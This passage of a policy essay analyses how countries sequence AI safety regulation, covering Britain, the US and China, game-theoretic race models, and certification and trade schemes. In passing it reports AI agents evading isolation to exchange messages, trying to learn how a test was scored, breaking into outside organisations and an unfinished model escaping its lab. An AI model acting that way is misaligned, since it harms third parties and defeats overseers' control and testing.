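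Japan diverged from the EU, but it is less clear whether it was free riding. Japanese users benefit if developers make models safer everywhere to satisfy the EU or California, and Japan bears little of the cost. But Japan's stated reasons for a light law are growth and flexibility, which would have applied even if nobody else had regulated.

### The United Kingdom: testing first and a law later

Britain has not passed the AI law it promised. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans, the new Labour government proposed to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A critical article, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, mentions talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025. Neither had appeared by the spring of 2026.

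The original plan was narrow, covering what the government called "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that developers would have had to submit models to the AI Security Institute, a government body, for testing. By June 2025 the government had delayed the plan to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, over which the government was already fighting with artists such as Elton John.

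Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, a commentary from the law firm Lewis Silkin, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation made other governments less ambitious. If so, British and American efforts were strategic complements, and Britain's delay was not free riding, because Britain did less when the United States did less. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on press reports and a law firm's suspicion.

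Britain has meanwhile paid for a good deal of preventive safety work, even though it has no frontier AI law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voluntarily give its AI Security Institute early access to their models. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Testing models before release helps to protect other countries too.

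The weakness of this access is that others can withdraw it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration for a time prevented testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. Narayan announced on 12 October that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could have made access a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer might have obeyed the US government instead and left the British market.

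The Institute also cannot stop a release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) pointed out on 14 September. The committee, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The bill would ban some uses, require advance approval for some high-risk systems and place duties on companies throughout the supply chain. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an adequate approach, so the committee was asking Britain to do more than catch up with another country. Most of the committee's concerns, such as discrimination and privacy, are closer to the EU's postponed high-risk rules than to its frontier duties.

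A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, dealt with frontier AI more directly. In November its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to examine models. It recommended a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the Institute. The regulator would be able to pause dangerous training and delay or forbid a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. None of the three American state laws grants powers that extensive.

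The government has accepted neither plan. It replied to the human rights committee on 20 November without committing to an AI bill or a new statutory body, as Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of Parliament that common international principles should come before a national bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will agree on these principles at a summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that governments might need safeguards sooner.

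Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" covers human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also offered other countries the Institute's expertise. If the G20 agreed, no member would have to regulate first, but a country that opposes regulation could hold up the rest. Australia had announced mandatory duties three weeks earlier without waiting for an agreement.

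The bill Britain is passing is a mainly defensive cybersecurity measure that tightens the rules for essential services such as hospitals and power companies. In October Narayan proposed amending it to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement placed no obligation on AI developers. She added that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators that an AI system attacks.

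Britain has postponed its frontier law but continued its testing. If it later uses the Institute's findings to write a better law, the delay will have served partly as a way of learning. So far, the reasons given for the delay have been investment, relations with Washington and the wish for an international agreement, none of which depends on what the first laws elsewhere achieve.

### The precautionary case and the risk of early mistakes

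Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures if delay could do serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment. States also have a duty to protect the right to life. They conclude that states must act before anyone can say how large the risk of extinction is, since experts generally agree that it is above zero.

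The second step is the easiest to dispute. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate what the principle legally requires, so a government could deny that it creates a binding duty to regulate AI. A government that accepted the duty would still not know how much testing to require, and could claim that a weak law was enough. Precaution can also be a reason to oppose a rule that delays a medicine AI would have helped to discover. The argument is more convincing as a case against using uncertainty to excuse inaction than as a guide to what governments should do.

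British ministers face that kind of uncertainty. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. By precautionary reasoning, that warning is a reason to act before the G20 summit, because a better forecast might arrive too late to be useful.

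The argument against regulating early is that early rules lock in mistakes. A threshold based on computing power may soon cover the wrong models, and companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it burdens new competitors. Fear of regulation can also discourage useful work. Gans cites research which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. But that extension was only a possibility, so the evidence also counts against waiting. A government that promises an AI bill for two years without publishing one leaves companies with the same kind of uncertainty.

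The weight each argument deserves depends on which mistake is harder to undo. The EU amended its AI Act within two years of its entry into force, and South Korea can change its computing threshold by decree, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The danger of lock-in is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical standards that companies will build their products around. It is a weak reason to delay requiring incident reports or access for evaluators, because a legislature can easily change these requirements and they supply evidence for later rules. The narrow bill that Britain shelved in 2025 was mostly about access for evaluators.

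## The United States and China: who restrains frontier AI first

Britain, Japan and South Korea build few of the most capable models, so their delays have little effect on the frontier. An American delay would have more, because the United States leads. China is closest behind, and officials in both countries worry about how the other would use the time if their own country delayed.

### The argument against going first

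If the United States limited large training runs for a year, Chinese developers could continue theirs. If they got ahead, the most capable systems would come from laboratories outside American jurisdiction. The United States would also have used up the lead that would have let it be more cautious later, at the most dangerous stage, and repealing the limit would not restore that lead. A government that takes the danger seriously may find this argument against a limit especially persuasive, because it trusts itself to be more careful than its rival.

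The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most intellectual work. President Trump similarly said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

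The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It says that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, identifies three premises that it needs:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows developers enough to matter.
3. Getting there first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

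He rejects all three.

### Does a lead last?

Abiri's best evidence against a durable American lead comes from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese companies.

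Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper methods, openly released models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers. He also doubts that export controls on chips preserve a lead, citing a study that found no sign of harm to innovation among thirty semiconductor companies.

These test scores probably exaggerate the convergence. Two models that answer nearly every question correctly will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder problems. The scores also date from early 2025, so they can't settle whether the United States was ahead in November 2026, when Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was. Both men have an interest in saying so.

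A more serious objection is that even a short lead can be worth having. A government may race to avoid being behind for even six months. If AI begins to speed up AI research, those six months could matter far more than a longer lead did in 2023. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

Fast copying also supports both sides of the argument, because it reduces what a front-runner gains by racing but shortens the time it can pause without losing its lead. The size of these effects depends on how much the laggard relies on copying, as in Gan's model.

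### Does regulation slow anyone down?

Abiri argues that clear rules often speed up innovation, because companies hesitate when they do not know what they may be liable for. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness.

A small rise in a factory's costs may be a poor guide to a race that developers measure in months. The stage at which a rule applies matters more. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model every 16 weeks, and a law requires six weeks of testing. If the tests come before release and staff can start the next training run while they are under way, customers wait six weeks longer but research continues at nearly full speed. If the next run can't start until the tests are complete, each cycle takes 22 weeks and the laboratory's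 pace falls by 27 percent.

Most existing duties resemble the first rule or are even less burdensome. Publishing a safety framework, as California requires, hardly delays training. Limits on training itself are more like the second rule, and they are the measures that could have stopped an unfinished model from reaching the Australian health portal. Abiri's case is therefore good for the rules that governments have passed, but weaker for some rules that would prevent more harm.

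Where Abiri is right that a rule would not slow AI development, the front-runner's dilemma disappears, because a country can adopt the rule without losing ground in the race, whatever its rival does. He argues that countries still refuse such rules because companies prefer freedom and politicians prefer a simple story about winning.

### Does getting there first make a country safer?

Abiri's third objection concerns dangers over three periods. In the near term, unregulated AI helps people break into computers or spread false information. In the medium term, it may help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, developers may build systems that nobody can control. Racing makes these capabilities arrive sooner, and if a country's lead is short, its adversary soon has them too.

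Bessent gave the best reply in November when, according to Frudd, he said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This argument has some merit, because an American safety rule does not stop a criminal from using a Chinese model, and a bank under attack would want a tool at least as good as the attacker's.

But his claim that such attacks all come from Chinese models is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's acknowledgment that its own agents broke into outside systems. Moving faster also doesn't protect a laboratory from losing control of its own system. Which game the two countries are playing depends largely on how much weight that danger deserves.

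### When a first move is exploited and when it is matched

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model to compare these games. Each side can pause or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first to succeed takes something from the other, but with probability q it loses control of its system, which is disastrous for both.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and disaster costs each side 40. If both pause, each gets 0. If both race, they have equal chances of winning, so the gains and losses cancel out on average and only the risk of disaster remains. The expected payoffs are:

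racing alone = 10(1 − q) − 40q

pausing alone = −10(1 − q) − 40q

both racing = −40q

With q at 10 percent, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China pauses | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −13, 5 |
| US races | 5, −13 | −4, −4 |

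If the United States pauses first, China gets a payoff of 0 if it also pauses and 5 if it races. China therefore races, which leaves the United States with −13. The United States foresees this, so it does not pause.

When q is 30 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch something smaller alone.

| | China pauses | China races |
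| --- | --- | --- |
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −19, −5 |
| US races | −5, −19 | −12, −12 |

Here each side wants to do what the other does, whether that is pausing or racing. If they choose at the same time, both may race because each fears the other will. If the United States visibly pauses first, China gets 0 by pausing and −5 by racing, so it pauses too.

The change happens where racing against a paused rival stops paying. If winning is worth W and disaster costs D, that point is

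q = W/(W + D),

or 20 percent in this example. The essay uses this result against Hunter Ash, who argues for racing and claims that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. In this model the cutoff reaches 50 percent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Someone who thinks disaster nine times as bad should want to match a pause once q passes 10 percent.

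The essay assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but in the comments its writer considers the case where the loser's system is also dangerous. If both race and each has an independent 30 percent chance of losing control, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent.

| | China pauses | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −19, −5 |
| US races | −5, −19 | −20.4, −20.4 |

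Only the last cell has changed, but the United States now does better by pausing even if China races, because a second racer adds more danger than the chance of winning is worth. Under these assumptions, this is true when q is above W/D, or 25 percent. Pausing first is therefore safe and likely to be matched, though a country whose rival raced anyway would still end up with −19.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also call the competition a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They point out that one country can use a model without preventing another from using it, and that the United States and China both gain from trade and from avoiding escalation by mistake. They contrast this situation with the car race in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Their case for cooperation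 is reasonable, but gains from trade don't show that China would match an American pause. That depends on what China thinks it would gain by continuing, which they do not estimate.

The tables also use the same estimate of the danger, q, for both countries. Suppose instead that the United States puts q at 30 percent and China puts it at 10 percent. If the United States pauses, China expects to gain 5 by racing, so it races. The United States then gets −19 by its own estimate, compared with −12 if it had raced too. A front-runner therefore needs to know whether the laggard is also afraid, because its own fear is a poor guide to whether others will follow its restraint.

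An American pause might itself frighten China, the laggard, if Chinese officials concluded that American evaluators had found something alarming. They might instead suspect a trick, or think the Americans had hit a technical problem. None of these tables helps much if neither side can tell whether the other has paused.

### From a federal duty to a voluntary accord

The United States briefly moved first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, as Abiri recounts.

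| Date | Federal measure | What it asks of developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Biden's order | A duty to report large training runs and test results |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Trump's order | Voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before release |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

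Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its contents. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Illinois will require an outside audit by law from 2028. The Accord calls for something similar sooner, but includes no way to enforce it.

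California, New York and South Korea all use the threshold from the 2023 US order, even though the federal government has abandoned the order. This suggests an American rule can spread even when the US has no plan to spread it.

### China's rules for services

China regulated before the United States. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, about eleven weeks before Biden's executive order on AI. According to Abiri, the measures require companies to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values".

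Officials dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from the draft, and Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous". Abiri sees this as China's own version of the Regulation Sacrifice. He quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, another legal scholar, who argues that a lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. He concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, since outsiders can't observe the government's deliberations.

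If he is right about both countries, each would be doing less because the other does less, as with Britain's delay, and neither would be free riding. Strategic complements can therefore lower standards as well as raise them.

China has since added other binding rules for AI services. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and rules on services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. These rules deal mainly with what a service tells or shows its users, such as politically unwelcome answers, so they do little to protect people in other countries.

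China addresses catastrophic risk mainly in guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with making weapons, but developers have no legal duty to follow it. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public, so they would not cover an unfinished model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's prototype did.

China has one advantage as a possible follower because its officials already review many AI services before the public can use them. Neither the European Commission nor the American government has to approve a model before release. China could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing review. It would still need specialists to run them, and a security assessment designed to find forbidden content may be little help in detecting an AI agent's hidden ability to break into networks.

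### The breaches and the companies' response

The danger became more concrete in the summer of 2026. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

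On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri notes. Now he proposed three steps:

- placing outside evaluators inside AI companies,
- coordinating the pace of progress across the industry,
- and seeking cooperation between countries.

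Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

OpenAI's pledge is good evidence that it was following Anthropic. Both companies had suffered similar incidents, which might explain why both wanted more caution, but Altman offered the same measure as Amodei and presented it as a response to Amodei's. Of the three steps, it was also the one that would slow development least. Evaluators can work inside a laboratory while it continues to train models, so OpenAI could match Anthropic without falling behind. For that reason, the pledge is little evidence of whether OpenAI would match a slowdown.

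In late September, OpenAI said it would, on its own initiative, pause other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). OpenAI, a leading company, had restrained itself first, but it was fixing its own failures and had not asked its competitors to join. Earlier that month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

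A company can also abandon a commitment more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Abiri gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons and later dropped the promise. A company's commitment also binds no other company. If OpenAI slows down, its customers may move to Meta, and a Chinese developer faces one fewer American competitor. A federal law would bind all the American companies at once, so China would have a larger commitment to match.

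Trump showed no wish for such a law. On the day of the Accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. These remarks suggest that he puts q in the payoff tables quite low. But after the summit he also told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports, so the Chinese government can infer little about his position from his public remarks.

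### What the two governments agreed

The governments had started talking before that. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said they had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

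ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American announcement and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Neither defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

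Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would have been a modest but useful preventive measure, since better Chinese tests would protect Americans too.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention any exchange of testing methods. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue that month, so if any technical exchange took place, it was not made public.

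The most definite result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that this agreement was missing from every written statement released after the talks. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers more decisions, but each side has less to hold the other to because the released statements don't include it.

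Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That may be why it was possible. A promise to keep a person in charge of major military operations limits how a country uses AI, but neither that promise nor a channel for incidents slows the development of the next model. The best choice differs among the three games only when restraint could make a country lose the race, and the leaders announced nothing about restraint of that kind.

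Meanwhile, the United States was trying to slow China down. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If these controls work, they will lengthen the American lead and make a later pause less risky. But they may also convince China that talk of restraint is meant to keep it behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

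The summer's breaches were public, and both governments could see that an escaped agent might one day break into a Chinese or American power station. They then announced the same measures together, which is evidence that an incident can prompt both countries to act at once. There is little evidence here that one country followed the other. That would require one country to accept a burdensome limit and the other to adopt it afterwards.

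The incident channel could provide a small test. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The first government to report its own escaped system through the channel would have to admit an embarrassing failure and might have to reveal something about an unreleased model, without knowing whether the other would do the same.

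## Making the first move conditional: certification, trade restrictions and treaty thresholds

A government that restrains its AI developers without asking for anything in return may have little to offer when it later wants other countries to do the same. Economists noticed this problem in pollution control, where environmental groups often urge their own government to cut emissions first to set a good example. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) models two countries, one of which cuts emissions more than its economic interest requires.

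If the countries never negotiate and one raises its effort, the other cuts its own, but by a smaller amount. In the earlier pre-emption example, A and B each made an effort of 10. If A raises its effort to 14 out of conviction, B's best reply is to cut its effort to 8, so A's 4 additional units add only 2 to the total.

Adopting a safety measure first, as an example to others, can do more harm just before negotiations. Suppose a measure costs the country that adopts it 15 and prevents damage of 10 in each of two countries, A and B. Neither would adopt it alone. If they negotiate before either has acted, they can agree that both will adopt it, and each gains 5. But if A has already adopted it permanently, B gains 10 by doing nothing and would gain only 5 if it adopted the measure too, so it declines. A loses 5, and only one country has the measure. A could still pay B to join, but B would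 want at least 5.

Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, summarizes Hoel as finding that a unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself and at worst raises them. Hoel concluded that "it might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their government into going first. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, found that when countries do not know each other's costs, a commitment to large cuts leaves less to gain from an agreement and so makes an efficient one less likely.

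Brandt answers that going first can show others that the measure is cheap, provided costs are similar everywhere. However, the country that goes first tends to be the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so it has probably overestimated their response. *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, 2018) collects ways in which a unilateral cut can raise or lower emissions elsewhere, so Hoel's result describes a risk and does not always hold.

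In the example, A can avoid the problem by offering to adopt the measure on the condition that B does too. B then has to choose between getting 5 and getting nothing.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose making trade depend on safety rules. Their scheme has four steps:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization, which works out minimum standards with national regulators.
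2. Each state puts the standards into law and polices its own companies.
3. The organisation audits the state and certifies it if its laws, and its capacity to enforce them, are good enough.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states advanced chips and other inputs.

Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it leaves punishment to its members. If the American regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so a government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to keep its oversight up to standard.

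Trager and colleagues sketch a standard for frontier AI under which each state would require three kinds of licence. The numbers in their sketch are examples, and regulators would have to adjust the computing threshold as methods improve.

| Licence for | Suggested size | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each frontier model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Describe the data and hardware before training, assess the risks, control access afterwards |
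| AI companies | Those training models above a set amount of computing | Prove that systems are secure, show a record of compliance |
| Data centres | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Turn away unlicensed developers, account for every chip, report frontier training |

This is far stricter than any existing law. The threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, and the duties start before training. Neither the EU nor the United States would qualify today, because neither licenses models. China reviews many public services before release but does not license training runs.

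Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishment is costly and each would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate.

### When joining pays

Suppose the trade affected by these rules is worth 60 a year to a country, and meeting the standard costs it 20. Outside the scheme, the country can trade only with other uncertified countries. Inside, it can trade only with certified ones. If certified countries account for a share s of its trade, joining pays when

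60s − 20 > 60(1 − s),

which means that s must be above two thirds.

| Share of trade with certified countries | Value of staying out | Value of joining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 36 | 4 |
| 60% | 24 | 16 |
| 70% | 18 | 22 |
| 90% | 6 | 34 |

The scheme is therefore hard to start, but once it is large, outsiders have a strong reason to join. If members could keep trading with outsiders, a newcomer would keep all its trade, and joining would be worthwhile as soon as s passed one third. But some members would then probably supply the outsiders, which would weaken the reason to join. The stricter version can also collapse. If members account for 70 percent of trade and one with 10 percent leaves, the remaining members all do better outside. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

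A front-runner that controls scarce inputs needs fewer partners at the start. Suppose a laggard would lose 12 without access to the front-runner's market and another 30 without its chips. It would lose 42 in total by staying out, so it joins. If it learns to make chips nearly as good, it would lose only 5 without the foreign ones, or 17 in total, so it stays out.

The United States is nearest to the stronger position, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. It still needs Taiwan, which manufactures them, and the Netherlands, which supplies essential machinery. It has also lost part of this advantage by restricting China's access to advanced chips for reasons other than safety, since a threat to withhold chips means little to a country that already cannot buy them. To give China a reason to seek certification, the United States would have to promise to relax its controls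 once China qualified. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would probably not be enough to obtain chips, since export controls also depend on other considerations. That is realistic, but without assured access to chips, China, whose membership matters most, would lose much of the reward for joining.

Australia has neither the chips nor the leading AI companies. If it refused AI from uncertified countries, it would lose the American models its businesses use, while the United States would lose only a small market. Losing the EU's much larger market would hurt a developer, but an EU ban would invite retaliation, and Trump has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules. A country that controls neither the chips nor the companies would need a large group of partners before it refused uncertified AI.

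### Who writes the standard, and who can meet it

The largest developers might shape the standard to suit themselves and burden smaller competitors. Trager and colleagues call industry capture an ever-present concern in such bodies. Two of the twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft, which the scheme would regulate. One model they describe is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic groups equal voting power. Another is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade the United States and China to take part, but they would also give the countries with the most to lose from a strict standard a large say in writing it.

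Poorer states have the opposite problem. Few could staff a regulator able to examine frontier models, and without a certificate they could lose access to chips and AI products even if nobody on their territory trained anything dangerous. Under the proposal, the new organisation would inspect companies on behalf of any state that asked. Aviation is somewhat encouraging here too. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016 found serious problems, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. But teaching inspectors to enforce a settled standard is easier than helping a country keep up with rules that change with every generation of models.

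### The Montreal Protocol

Trade restrictions helped bring free riders into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States had acted first, banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. A few countries did the same, but the European Community made a much smaller cut.

The Montreal Protocol set a ratification threshold and restricted trade with non-members. It would take effect only after at least 11 states, together responsible for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. A year after it took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from them. South Korea, a large exporter of such products,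 joined in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The economist Scott Barrett explains this success by the same kind of tipping point as in the table above. Once enough countries had joined, each of the others did better by joining than by losing its trade with them. The entry threshold protected the earliest members, since nobody had to bear the restrictions until the group was large. The threat to cut trade was also credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Otherwise, CFC production could have moved to non-members. Developing countries received extra time and, from 1990, money to pay for the change.

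Trager and colleagues note that companies facing strict rules at home want foreign competitors to face them too, and that this apparently contributed to American industry's support for the Protocol. Frontier developers bound by California's law might support a wider regime for the same reason.

The Montreal Protocol is harder to copy for AI because no safer substitute does everything that a more capable model can do, whereas chemical companies could replace CFCs with other products and profit from selling them. The lack of a substitute is a serious obstacle to a limit on training, because the developer gives up the product itself, but a smaller one to a testing rule, since customers can still buy a model that has passed its tests.

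Violations would also be harder to detect for AI than for CFCs. An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a car designed with the help of an uncertified model contains no trace of it. The Protocol's members considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import rule would cover the AI equivalent of those products. A narrower ban, on access to uncertified models and on the sale of chips, would be easier to enforce. Scientists could also detect violations of the Protocol from a distance by measuring the air, but such measurements can't reveal a training run. In 2018 they showed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

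The largest difference may be that governments expect AI to help them win wars, whereas their militaries had little reason to oppose the Protocol. Trager and colleagues leave military systems out of their scheme for that reason, hoping that civilian rules will later serve as a testing ground for military ones. A certified country could therefore run a military project that no outsider had examined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur in national AI rules. Governments often publish no separate rules for military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

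### Paying for each other's prevention

Countries can also pay another country to do more, rather than punish it for doing too little. Varian, whose theorem predicts that moving in turn never increases the amount of a public good provided, also designed a remedy in which each party subsidises the other's contribution. Each jurisdiction first names the share of the other's costs that it will pay, and then both decide how much to contribute.

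In the earlier example, A and B valued safety at 10 and 6, and the efficient total was 16. At that total, another unit is worth 10/16, or 0.625, to A and 6/16, or 0.375, to B. Suppose A pays 62.5 percent of B's costs, and B pays 37.5 percent of A's. A unit that B provides then costs B 0.375, which is what it is worth to B at that total, so B wants a total of 16. A unit that A provides costs A 0.625, so A wants the same total.

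Self-interest leads A and B to these rates because each can buy prevention either by providing it or by subsidising the other's. Suppose instead that A offered to pay 50 percent of B's costs and B offered to pay about 17 percent of A's, so that both wanted a total of 12 units. A unit would then cost A 0.83 if A provided it and 0.50 if B did. If A was providing any of the 12 units, it would gain by raising its offer slightly, because B would then want a little more than 12 and provide them all. If B was providing all 12, it would gain by raising its own offer slightly, because A would then provide them all. If the two offers added up to more than 100 percent, each would pay more for the other's units than for its own, so whichever was subsidising the other's units would gain by cutting its offer. Both will keep their rates only when the rates add up to 100 percent of the cost. Varian proved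 that the resulting total is efficient.

| Arrangement | Total prevention | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
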